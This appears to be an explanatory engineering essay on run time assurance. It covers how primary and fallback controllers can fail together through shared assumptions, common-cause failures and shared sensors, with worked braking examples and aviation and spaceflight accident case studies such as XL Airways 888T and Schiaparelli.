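# Shared assumptions that can defeat a primary controller and its fallback together

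## Primary controllers, fallback controllers and conditional guarantees

The primary controller is the program that normally runs a physical system, such as a chemical reactor or a car, which control engineers call the plant. A fallback controller is another program, usually a simple one, that takes over when engineers can no longer trust the primary. A monitor checks the primary's commands during operation and passes control to the fallback when they are no longer acceptable.

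*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) surveys this arrangement, which it calls run time assurance. It opens with a rescue in May 2016 in which the primary controller was a person. A student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A fallback called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the desert. Engineers have reinvented the idea many times, so the fallback is also called the backup, baseline, recovery, reversionary or safety controller.

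The safety argument does not depend on how the primary controller works. Verifying the monitor and the fallback therefore gets no harder as the primary grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat that work when they retrain or replace the primary. This is most useful for neural networks, which are often too complex for rigorous guarantees on the controller itself. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the arrangement should increase confidence in a system, and that designers still need some confidence in the primary.

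### A car with a learned driver and a simple brake

Suppose a car's primary controller is a neural network that learned to drive from recorded traffic. It usually drives well, but nobody can prove that it will never hit a stopped truck. The fallback only holds the wheel straight and brakes hard until the car stops.

The monitor needs to know when braking will still work. Asking whether the car has hit anything yet is no use, as Hobbs and colleagues show with a car heading for a wall: at two feet from the wall and 100 miles per hour the car is undamaged, and no controller can save it. What counts is the recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. For a car braking in a straight line, a state belongs to the recovery region if

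v² / (2a) ≤ d

where v is the speed, a the deceleration under full braking and d the distance to the obstacle. The left side is the stopping distance.

To illustrate a switch to the fallback, suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The network treats a stopped truck as about to move off and holds the car's speed. The monitor runs ten times a second.

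Each cycle begins with a state estimate. No controller has access to the true speed or distance, so the car estimates both from its cameras, radar and wheel sensors and acts on those estimates. The monitor then calculates where the car would be one cycle later if it carried out the network's latest command. At 28 metres from the truck, the predicted distance is 26 metres, which leaves room for a 25-metre stop, so the monitor allows the command. A tenth of a second later, at 26 metres, the predicted distance is 24 metres, which is outside the recovery region. This predicted exit is the trigger, the event on which the monitor hands control to the fallback. The monitor discards the network's command, the fallback starts braking at 26 metres, and the car stops with one metre to spare. A real designer would want a larger margin and would shrink the recovery region by a buffer so that the handover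 came earlier.

Designers can compute the recovery region in advance, as in the formula above, or have the monitor simulate the fallback in every cycle. With simulation, the monitor accepts a state if the simulated run avoids every obstacle and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. Auto GCAS does this by projecting its own pull-up manoeuvre and comparing the path with a terrain map. Simulation handles complicated plants and changing surroundings better, but it relies on an accurate forecast, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the forecast can become more sensitive to noise the further ahead it runs.

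Some monitors return control to the primary controller as soon as the danger condition clears, while others keep the fallback in control until the plant meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground threat. For a driverless car, the condition might be that a person has inspected the car.

### The Simplex architecture and its relatives

The primary-and-fallback arrangement owes much of its present form to the Simplex architecture, which began in industrial control. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted plants and defence systems to be able to install new control software while running, even if the new software had bugs. The standard protection at the time was replication, in which several computers ran copies of one program and the system used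 the majority output. Replication protects against a broken computer but not against a design error, because every copy contains the error. It also led to what Sha and colleagues called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect; if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

Their solution was to pair controllers that behave differently but both meet the same requirements. Similarly, an airliner's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks work differently, but either can keep the passengers alive. A new controller designed for better performance runs the plant, and a trusted safety controller takes over if the plant leaves its permitted states. To demonstrate this, they balanced an inverted pendulum and invited audience members to insert any bugs they liked into the control software.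 They reported that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it.

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) worked through the control questions in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* and applied the design to a vapour deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha (2001) restated the principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation from Sha's department, describes Simplex more broadly, as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still propose Simplex in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, where they put a Simplex layer underneath vehicles and robots that use large pretrained models, with a verified safe controller ready to intervene.

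Reinforcement learning, in which a controller (called a policy) improves by trial and error, uses similar designs. A shield overrides unsafe actions, often while the policy is still training. A safety filter adjusts the command instead of switching controllers. In each cycle, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the safe command nearest to the one the primary issued. A backup policy is the fallback in designs that simulate ahead, and it can be a neural network, provided the monitor checks each plan before relying on it.

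### What the guarantee depends on

These designs offer conditional guarantees, which are proofs that the system stays safe if certain assumptions hold. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove an unusually strong one that requires no verification of either the primary or the fallback controller. The fallback proposes a sequence of commands, which for a car might mean steering to the roadside and stopping. The monitor stores the sequence only after checking that it would keep the system safe indefinitely. They show that if the monitor is correct and a safe sequence is stored at the start, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output. The proof is by induction, since every command comes from a stored safe sequence and the monitor only ever replaces such a sequence with another safe one.

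That covers any bug in either controller, but only if the monitor is correct. A correct monitor accepts a sequence only if, according to the equation that models the plant, the state remains acceptable at every later step for every disturbance in a given set. All the claims about the physical world are contained in that definition. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that their checks need an accurate model, but do not consider this overly burdensome because conventional control theory needs one too. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers conventional proofs, but it gives no reason to expect the model to be accurate when the fallback has to act.

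For the braking car, a typical proof needs at least these statements to be true:

1. The model of the plant is right: full braking slows the car at 8 metres per second squared.
2. Disturbances such as slopes and gusts stay within the bounds that the proof allows.
3. The state estimate is accurate, so that 26 metres on the computer is close to 26 metres on the road.
4. The actuators work, here the brakes and the steering.
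5. The switch comes in time.

Hobbs and colleagues write that real systems generally deviate from their models, and that a significant deviation invalidates the guarantees. The usual remedy is to add an unknown disturbance to the equations, bound its size, and require safety for every disturbance within the bound. If slopes and wind could reduce the car's braking deceleration by up to 1 metre per second squared, the worst-case stopping distance would grow from 25 metres to about 29, and the monitor would have to hand over earlier. The proof still doesn't cover disturbances beyond the bound, and raising the bound makes the fallback interrupt more often.

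The state estimate deserves particular suspicion because a wrong one can make a good fallback dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues mention a case that the designers of Auto GCAS had to rule out, in which the inertial navigation system fails and the aircraft rolls upside down and pulls into the ground. Auto GCAS must therefore not start a recovery while a subsystem it depends on has failed. This requirement prevents the harmful manoeuvre but leaves the aircraft without a fallback until the fault clears. An F-16 still has a pilot who is normally conscious and able to fly it, whereas a driverless car with the same rule would have only its neural network.

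The early Simplex work also had this dependence. Sha and colleagues assumed that the plant's states are observable and controllable, meaning roughly that the state can be worked out from measurements and steered by commands. In the newer design of Zheng and colleagues, planning and run-time monitoring both use a symbolic world model, an explicit description of the objects around the vehicle and their relations. Neural perception helps build this model. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions affect the description, and they want components to report "unknown" when they cannot support an answer.

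The proof assumes a fixed set of possible actuator commands, which designers derive in advance from what the hardware can do. A leaking brake line shrinks the real set without changing the one in the proof. Physical damage can also change the plant's behaviour so much that a Simplex design no longer suits it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha set out to address this problem in *RSimplex*. Timing is easier to overlook. A half-second delay between trigger and braking adds 10 metres to the example car's stopping distance, when it had only one metre to spare.

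Some engineers write such assumptions down as contracts. Each contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs, and one component's guarantee becomes an assumption of the next. The contract records which component, or which fact about the road, has to make an assumption true, but recording the assumption does not make it true.

### Redundancy and common-cause failure

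A fallback is a form of redundancy: it provides a second way to do a job if the first fails. Redundancy helps most when the two fail independently, and reliability engineers have known for decades that they often don't. *Common-mode/common cause failure*, a review in *Nuclear Safety*, traces the problem back to the first attempts to gain reliability through redundancy. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a later note in the same journal, reports common-cause failures in virtually all complex systems that rely on redundancy.

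A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components because of one event or flaw. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in an international vocabulary for electrical engineers, adds that the components would otherwise be considered independent. In a common-mode failure, as defined in Electropedia's *common mode failures* (2024), components fail in the same way, but possibly from different causes.

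The car can illustrate both common-cause and common-mode failure. Suppose mud covers a camera that the network and the monitor both depend on. The network doesn't see the truck and drives on, while the monitor overestimates the distance and hands over to the brakes too late. This is a common-cause failure because the mud causes both errors, even though the errors differ. Now suppose that two wheel-speed sensors both freeze at their last reading, one because of a loose connector and the other because of a software bug. This is a common-mode failure, since the sensors fail in the same way for separate reasons. If both sensors froze because they shared a power supply, the failure would be both common-cause and common-mode.

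The literature uses "common cause" and "common mode" inconsistently. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry taken from the International Atomic Energy Agency, requires both the same manner of failure and a single cause. IADC Lexicon's *Common-Cause Failure* quotes a petroleum industry standard, which explains that components with a shared cause normally fail in the same way, so people say "common mode" for both. The standard describes the term as imprecise. For a primary controller and its fallback, engineers need to look for a shared cause. Designers deliberately make the two controllers different, so one event may well produce different symptoms in each, and an engineer who searches only for matching symptoms will miss it.

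Simplex removes one important common cause of failure, a design error repeated in every copy of a program, but others remain. Both controllers drive the same car on the same road, always through the same tyres and often through the same sensors. The fallback takes over when something unusual has happened, and the same event may also make the fallback's assumptions false. For example, heavy rain can cause errors in a network trained mostly on dry roads, so the monitor hands control to the fallback, which brakes. If the rain has also halved the grip of the tyres, the car needs 50 metres to stop, but the monitor has allowed for only 25.

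## What it means for two controllers to share an assumption

In that example, the car fails even though the network, the monitor and the brakes all work as designed, because the rain has changed the road from the one they were designed for. To describe such cases exactly, let A_P be everything that must be true of the world for the primary controller's guarantee to hold, and A_F the same for the fallback's. Engineers can seldom prove a guarantee for a neural network, so for a learned primary controller, A_P means the conditions under which they have good reason to trust it, such as a road that resembles the ones in the training data. For the braking car, A_F includes an accurate distance estimate and working brakes.

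### The four premises behind a fallback

The argument that a fallback protects the system has four premises:

1. The monitor triggers in time, without delay once a trigger is due.
2. At the handover, the state is inside the recovery region.
3. A_F is true at that moment, and stays true until the plant is safe.
4. If A_F is true and the state starts inside the recovery region, the fallback keeps the plant safe.

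The first premise can be true while the second is false. For example, if a truck pulls out 15 metres ahead of a car that needs 25 metres to stop, the monitor may react within a tenth of a second, but braking can't prevent the crash.

A safety proof normally establishes only the fourth premise, which an engineer can prove without seeing the car. For example, Wang and colleagues designed RSimplex for plants that suffer physical damage. They prove that the fallback keeps the state within its limits if the damage changes the plant's behaviour by no more than a known amount, one failure does not follow another too quickly, and the state is inside the safety envelope when control switches to the fallback. They also assume that no sensor or actuator fails. The proof does not establish whether a particular damaged aircraft meets these conditions.

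Wang and colleagues offer evidence for the first premise. They prove that their monitor correctly measures the change in the plant's behaviour, apart from its fastest fluctuations, whatever commands the primary issues. In 5,000 simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion, with damage at different moments, the monitor detected the damage within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of cases. These results are useful, but they depend on assumptions. The monitor works from the measured state, so it needs the sensors to be right, and a simulated aircraft always follows the simulator's equations.

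The second premise partly depends on the third. Designers calculate the recovery region from the fallback's model of the plant, so the region is right only if A_F is true. If A_F is false, the monitor may correctly report that the state is inside the calculated region even though the fallback can no longer save the plant from that state.

The third premise is a claim about the world at a particular moment. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) separates the same two tasks: ensuring that a system's internal model of the world is accurate, and ensuring that its actions are safe given that model. Some errors in the model are harmless. In their slides, Jha and colleagues require only that behaviour that looks safe in the model is safe in reality, not the reverse. For example, if the model places the truck two metres nearer than it is, the car just brakes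 early.

Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, defines the coverage of an assumption as the probability that it holds in the real system. The probability that a system behaves properly is roughly the probability that it does so when the assumption holds, multiplied by the coverage. A perfect proof raises the first factor to 1 but does not change the coverage. If the assumption fails, the system can stay safe only by luck. Kopetz (2004) wants designers to plan for this case with a "never-give-up strategy", which starts when faults exceed those the design assumed.

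### How often the fallback fails when it is needed

The relevant probability is that A_F is false given that the monitor has triggered. How often A_F is false across all of a car's journeys is a different measure, because most of those journeys never need the fallback.

Suppose that A_P is false in 1 mission in 100 and A_F in 1 in 1,000. Over 100,000 missions, A_P is then false in 1,000 and A_F in 100. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the monitor triggers in exactly the 1,000 missions where A_P is false. If the two assumptions fail independently, A_F will be false in about one of those 1,000 missions, so both are false in about 1 mission in 100,000.

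Now suppose that A_P also fails in 80% of the missions where A_F fails. Both assumptions then fail in 80 of 100,000 missions, which is 80 times the rate expected if the failures were independent. Each assumption still fails as often as before, so an engineer who measured the two rates separately could not distinguish the two cases. But A_F, which fails in 0.1% of all missions, now fails in 8% of the missions in which the fallback has to act.

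Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that some situations are harder to handle than others. If one channel fails, the situation is more likely to be a hard one, so the second channel is more likely to fail too. They conclude that if two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, we can't assume that both will fail together only once in a million, although the second channel may still bring a considerable benefit. Similarly, when analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assess a deficiency in one component of a plant, they adjust both that component's failure probability and the probability of a common-cause failure, because the deficiency could have affected the redundant components too.

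A checker is a program that looks for errors in a primary program's output. Knowing how dependable each program is is not enough to predict how dependable the pair will be, partly because the primary determines which outputs the checker receives. Many engineers expect a simple fallback to fail on different occasions from a complex primary because the two do such different jobs. Popov and Strigini (2010) examine this belief for checkers in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* and point out that a similar belief about independently written programs proved unfounded.

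Improving the primary can make an unchanged fallback fail in a larger share of the missions that need it. Suppose retraining prevents 900 of the 1,000 failures above, all in missions where the fallback would have worked. The fallback's assumption is now false in 80 of the remaining 100 missions, so its failure rate when needed rises from 8% to 80%. The number of dangerous missions is still 80. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli found in simulated driving that a better controller could make the safety monitor less effective. They also found that further training could make the controller's own behaviour safer but the vehicle less safe. That can happen if training replaces many errors that the monitor would have caught with a few that it misses.

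False alarms, by contrast, make the figure misleadingly low. If the monitor also triggered needlessly in 9,000 ordinary missions, A_F would be false in about 0.8% of handovers instead of 8%, but there would still be 80 dangerous missions. Engineers therefore need to know both how often the monitor triggers and how often A_F is false when it does.

### Weaker assumptions and independent assumptions

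A fallback can be worth having even if its assumptions are not at all independent of the primary's. Suppose the network weaves through traffic and needs distance estimates accurate to 1 metre, while the braking fallback needs them accurate only to 5 metres. The fallback's assumption, A_F, is then strictly weaker than the primary's, A_P. Whenever A_F fails, A_P fails too, because an error of more than 5 metres is also an error of more than 1 metre. With the same rates as before, the fallback still reduces dangerous missions from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

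Powell points out that if one assumption implies another, the implied assumption holds at least as often. He also notes that a system which works when either of two assumptions holds has at least the coverage of the better one, so both assumptions are false together no more often than the more reliable one is false. If the other three premises hold, an engineer who can show that A_F fails in at most 1 mission in 1,000 can use that figure as an upper limit on how often both fail, without arguing for independence. The evidence has to include missions in bad conditions, and claiming a lower rate requires some argument about independence.

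In the reverse case, A_F fails whenever A_P does. Suppose the network follows the lane markings and can tolerate a position error of 5 metres, while the fallback parks the car in a narrow emergency bay and can tolerate only 1 metre. Any position error too large for the network is also too large for the fallback, so the fallback does not protect against such errors. It can still park the car safely if the network fails because of a bug while the position is accurate.

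The table gives the number of missions out of 100,000 in which each assumption is false. The 2,000 in the last row is arbitrary, since A_F must in that case fail at least as often as A_P.

| Relation between the assumptions | A_P false | A_F false | Both false | A_F false when A_P is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 80% of A_F's failures coincide with A_P's | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 8% |
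| A_F strictly weaker | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| A_F fails whenever A_P does | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

A weaker assumption usually has drawbacks. A car that needs 25 metres to stop must start braking at an estimated distance of 26 metres if the estimate could be 1 metre too long, and at 30 metres if it could be 5 metres too long. The second design tolerates worse estimates, but its recovery region is smaller and it interrupts the network more often. Powell gives a similar example from computing, in which a system that must tolerate one faulty computer needs two computers if a faulty one simply stops, but four if it may behave in any way. The four-computer system assumes less, but it has more computers that can fail. Powell concludes that more permissive assumptions hold more often but do not necessarily make a system more dependable.

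### Three ways of sharing

Two controllers can share an assumption in three ways. In the simplest, both guarantees include the same assumption. The network and the fallback might both need the steering to respond within a tenth of a second, or both might assume the same tyre grip. An engineer can find this kind of sharing by comparing the two controllers' lists of assumptions, if both lists exist.

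Two different statements can also come from one source, such as a sensor, a map, a data sheet or a set of training data. Suppose the network assumes that the lane runs straight for the next 100 metres, a fallback that pulls over assumes that the hard shoulder is at least 2.5 metres wide, and both facts came from the same road survey. If the surveyor attached another road's records to this one, both statements may become false when the car reaches that stretch. Jha and colleagues allow a monitor to use a different model of the world from the component it guards, and they require both models to be accurate or to err on the safe side. Two models built from one survey would look separate but contain the same mistake. To find it, engineers have to trace each statement back to its source.

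Finally, one physical event can falsify two different assumptions that have no common source. The network might need visible lane markings, and the fallback might need an empty shoulder to stop on. Heavy snow hides the markings, and snowploughs then pile the snow on the shoulder. Comparing documents would not reveal this connection, so someone has to consider the effects of snow. Different designs do not in themselves protect against such events. The Boeing 777's two controllers control the same aircraft in the same weather, although *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on autonomous vehicles, describes the main one as complex and the secondary one as simpler and based on the control laws of the older 747.

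In all three cases, both guarantees depend on the same statement, such as "the survey is right" or "there is no heavy snow". If that statement is false, so are A_P and A_F. Often nobody has written it down, because each team listed only what its own controller needed.

### Hard cases

Suppose the primary uses a camera and the fallback uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The sensors come from different makers and have no parts in common, but a thick dust storm blinds both. This is a common-mode assumption failure, because one event has falsified both the assumption that the camera can see the road and the assumption that the lidar can measure distance. Using different sensors may still be a good choice, since a lighter storm might blind only one, and mud on the camera would leave the lidar working. Littlewood and Rushby note that nuclear plants commonly use protection channels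 that measure physically different quantities, such as temperature and pressure. How much this kind of diversity helps a car depends on how often the car meets storms that blind both sensors.

Two identical controllers share every assumption, but they can also fail together when all their assumptions are true. For example, a programmer's sign error could make both copies steer into a barrier on a clear day, even though the road, the car and the measurements are all as assumed. The fourth premise is false in this case, because the program does not do what its proof or its designers claimed. This is the common-cause failure that Simplex was meant to prevent, but it is not an assumption failure. It is better to limit A_P and A_F to statements about the plant, its surroundings and the measurements of them, even though "the program has no bugs" could also be called an assumption, because the remedies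 differ. Better verification would catch the sign error, but even a bug-free program could not detect its surroundings in the dust storm.

Some shared assumptions can't fail within the operating range. Both controllers in a car may assume normal gravity, and since no road will make that false, sharing the assumption adds nothing to the joint failure rate. Designers can sometimes create such an assumption. Powell considers computers that must detect one another's failures and therefore need messages to arrive within a known time. He gives each process a private network and treats the process and its network as a single unit for faults, so there is no separate network to fail. These assumptions are safe to share only while the operating range stays the same. Two controllers for a warehouse robot can safely share the assumption of a level floor until the owner moves the robot to a building with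 ramps.

### Single points of failure and broken components

A single point of failure is a part with no backup whose failure can bring down the whole system. Littlewood and Rushby mention an accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. The cause was a poor algorithm for removing spikes from measurements of the angle at which the wings met the air. Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls, but this algorithm had no diverse backup. Engineers can mark such a point on a system diagram and add a second component there. The car in the dust storm already has two of every important component, and its diagram shows no weak point. However, a single point of failure can create a shared assumption. If both controllers use the output of one filter, both need that output to be right.

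A broken component that both controllers need is a different problem from a false assumption that they share. If a dead battery shuts down both of a car's computers, neither controller can act, whether or not its assumptions are true. One way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine replacing every part with a new one of the same design, which would fix a broken component but not a false assumption. A new battery would restart the computers, but the dust would obstruct a new camera and lidar just as much, and new hardware would not correct the road survey.

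The categories overlap when a broken part feeds false data to both controllers. If a loose bracket tilts a sensor that both use, an assumption behind both guarantees becomes false, so the break is also a common-mode assumption failure. A mechanic who finds the bracket can fix it, but in the dust storm there is nothing to repair, and every component may pass its self-test while both controllers rely on false assumptions.

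## Shared sensors and state estimates

A tilted sensor causes harm by corrupting the state estimate. A program called an estimator computes this estimate by combining each new measurement with a prediction from the previous estimate. If both controllers use the estimate, one wrong measurement can distort the primary's command, the monitor's test against the recovery region and the fallback's command.

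### How one wrong measurement reaches both controllers

A simple estimator for the car's distance to the truck works like this in every cycle:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The prediction is the previous estimate minus the distance the car has travelled since. K, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimator moves towards each new measurement. With K = 0.2, random measurement errors of about 4 metres shrink to about 1.3 metres in the estimate, because they partly cancel from one cycle to the next. A constant error doesn't cancel, so smoothing only delays its effect. If a tilted sensor always reads 4 metres too far, the estimate is 0.8 metres too long after one cycle and 3.6 metres too long after ten cycles, or one second.

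Suppose the error has reached the full 4 metres when the car approaches the stopped truck at 20 metres per second. The network overestimates the distance to the truck and holds its speed. The monitor again hands over at an estimated 26 metres, but the true distance is 22 metres, and the car hits the truck at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). The monitor's formula was correct, but its distance estimate was wrong and it had no other measurement to check it against.

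Once the fallback has started, the error does no further harm in this car, because the fallback brakes as hard as it can regardless of distance. A gentler fallback might use the estimate to stop two metres short of the truck. With the same error, it would aim to stop two metres past the truck's rear bumper.

An error in measured speed causes a proportionally larger error in stopping distance, because stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. If the wheel sensors read 18 metres per second when the true speed is 20, the reading is 10% too low, but the calculated stopping distance is about 19% too low, at about 20 metres instead of 25.

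### Shared, similar and merged sensors

Giving each controller its own sensor of the same type protects against a broken unit or a loose bracket, but cold, water or dust beyond the design limits they share can stop both sensors.

Many systems merge readings from several sensors into one estimate that both controllers use. Merging usually makes the estimate more accurate, but it can also spread one sensor's fault to both controllers. Suppose one of a car's two distance sensors reads 4 metres too far. If the car averages the two readings, both controllers work with an error of 2 metres, which is too much if the car has only one metre to spare. If instead the network uses the faulty sensor while the monitor and fallback use the other, the car stops in time.

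Airliners also combine sensor readings. The flight-control computers of the Airbus A330 in the Learmonth accident averaged the readings of two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings. ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes Airbus's interim fix, which kept the average but removed a step that could hold an old value for 1.2 seconds and added checks on the consistency of all three of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors.

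### Two frozen sensors on flight 888T

If the angle of attack grows too large, the wings stall and lose lift. In normal law, the standard mode of an Airbus A320's flight controls, the computers prevent this by limiting the angle the pilot can command. The pilot is the primary controller and this protection is the fallback, much as Auto GCAS was for the unconscious F-16 pilot.

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an A320, took off from Perpignan to check the aircraft's systems before its return to Air New Zealand. In *Hands across the sea*, David and Sartorius (2011) describe the investigation by their employer, the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered two of the three sensors and froze during the cruise.

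The protection assumed that sensors 1 and 2 would follow the airflow. BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), whose findings Albright reproduces at length on an aviation website, reports that they froze at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Because they froze at almost the same time and angle, the system gave the crew no warning.

During the approach, the crew decided to demonstrate the protection at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus performs the check at 14,000. They reduced thrust and waited for the computers to intervene. The display should have shown them the speeds at which this would happen, but the computers calculated those speeds from the same frozen sensors that the protection relied on, so the speeds the crew saw were too low.

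The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, close to the correct angle of attack, which shows that the third sensor still worked. The captain added thrust and lowered the nose. Ten seconds later the flight controls changed to direct law, a simpler fallback mode in which the computers no longer adjust the horizontal stabiliser, the movable tailplane that balances the aircraft. The computers had already moved the stabiliser to its full nose-up position as the aircraft slowed. The engines, near full thrust, also pushed the nose up, and the captain could not hold it down with the stick. He did not turn the manual trim wheel, and he reduced thrust only briefly. All seven people on board died.

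CONF iture (2015), in *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, quotes an unsourced explanation for the change of law. According to that explanation, the speeds from two air-data units diverged as the aircraft rolled at a high angle of attack, and the computers rejected all three units. This is weaker evidence than the findings of the BEA, which reported only that the conditions for normal law no longer held.

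Direct law did not need the angle of attack, so the frozen sensors did not invalidate its assumptions. But they let the aircraft slow to a stall, with the stabiliser at its limit, before direct law took over. A fallback with sound assumptions can still fail if a shared measurement delays the handover until the plant is almost impossible to recover. The crew might still have recovered by using the trim wheel and reducing thrust, and they would have had more time to do so at 14,000 feet.

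The aircraft also had information that could have exposed the error. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The two estimates disagreed, and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice it.

### How a correct sensor can lose a vote

In its findings, the BEA states that the third sensor worked, but not that the computers rejected it. Germany's BFU documented such a rejection in a later incident on an A321, a longer version of the A320. According to the BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), two of the aircraft's sensors froze at a reading of about 4.5 degrees as it climbed out of Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board.

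The computers compare each of the three sensors with the average of all three, and reject a sensor that differs from the average by more than a set amount. While sensors 1 and 2 both pass, the computers use only those two. This comparison works well when one sensor fails. But when two freeze at the same angle, the average is twice as far from the correct sensor as from the frozen ones, so the correct sensor is always the first to be rejected. For example, if the true angle is 1.5 degrees and two sensors are frozen at 4.5, the average is 3.5, which is 2 degrees from the correct reading and 1 degree from the frozen ones.

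On the A321, the protection acted when nothing was wrong, whereas on flight 888T it had failed to act. The angle at which it intervenes falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. When this limit fell below the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees, the computers treated a normal climb as the start of a stall. After the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet by pulling the stick fully back. A minute after the autopilot disconnected, the computers had rejected the third sensor.

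The vote also misled people. The maintenance system reported a fault in the third sensor, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off its air-data unit if necessary. The crew did so, but nothing changed. The technicians then looked at the actual sensor values and suspected the other two sensors. When the crew switched off the second unit, almost an hour after the upset, the flight controls changed to alternate law, which has fewer protections. The nose-down command stopped and the autopilot worked again.

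Alternate law was a good fallback here because it no longer limited the angle of attack, so it did not depend on identifying which sensors were right. EASA, the European aviation regulator, had already published an emergency procedure for blocked sensors on this aircraft family (EASA, 2012). It required crews to switch off two of the three units if they could not stop the nose from dropping. After the A321 incident, Airbus issued a similar procedure, and EASA made it compulsory. EASA later allowed airlines to remove the procedure for certain combinations of sensors and flight computers.

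The Boeing 737 MAX had a simpler flaw, a single point of failure. The aircraft had two independent angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side (Fear of Landing, *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302*, 2023), but the MCAS function, which could trim the nose down automatically, used only one at a time. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a false reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and 346 people died. The other sensor was working, so comparing the two would have shown that something was wrong, and Boeing's later redesign does this. The A320 already compared its sensors, but the comparison failed because the two frozen ones agreed with each other.

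### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 although its sensors worked as built. It had no separate fallback controller, but its check between two kinds of sensor and its rule for what to do if that check failed both depended on the same estimate. Tolker-Nielsen, ESA's Inspector General, chaired the inquiry and describes the sequence of events in *ExoMars 2016* (2017), the public version of the inquiry report.

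An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measured how fast the lander was rotating, and the software added up these rates to estimate its orientation. The designers assumed that the rotation would stay within the IMU's range. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than the IMU could measure, and the IMU set a flag indicating that it had reached its limit. While the flag was set, the software calculated as if the lander were turning at the maximum rate in one direction, although it was swinging back and forth. This produced an error of about 165 degrees, so the estimated orientation was almost upside down.

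The designers had believed that the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured its duration when the IMU was delivered. At 150 degrees per second, which preflight simulations had shown to be possible, a 15-millisecond flag would add an error of about 2 degrees. An error of 165 degrees would take just over a second. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds.

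About a minute after the parachute opened, the lander switched on its radar, which measured the distance to the ground correctly. To turn this into an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical:

altitude = measured distance × cos(angle)

Because the cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, a correct distance of 3.7 kilometres becomes an altitude of about minus 3.6 kilometres. The estimate combined readings from two different kinds of sensor and placed the lander far underground, even though one of the sensors was correct.

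The software then compared the radar's results with those from the IMU, and the check correctly failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had considered only a fault in the radar, and the software did not test whether the estimated angle was wrong. They had also reasoned that landing without the radar was impossible, so the software used it anyway after five seconds.

Every later step relied on the false altitude. The lander released its parachute and started its thrusters. The software was supposed to run them until the lander's energy, calculated from height and speed, fell below a limit. Because the false altitude was a large negative number, the calculated energy was already below that limit, and the software shut the thrusters down after three seconds, at a true altitude of about 3.7 kilometres. The lander fell for another 34 seconds and hit the ground at about 150 metres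 per second.

Tolker-Nielsen recommends simple checks, for example that the altitude cannot be negative or drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in a second. A lander also needs a useful response to a failed check, which Schiaparelli lacked, so the investigators also called for backup modes for landing with degraded data. They believed that the radar could have supplied two of the lander's three angles, and that a landing might have been possible even after the IMU error.

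### What Air France 447 still had

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its three airspeed probes, which were all of the same type. The autopilot and normal law both relied on the assumption that the probes would give a consistent airspeed. When the measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law. Unlike the A320's computers on flight 888T, the A330's computers detected the inconsistency and stopped relying on the measurement.

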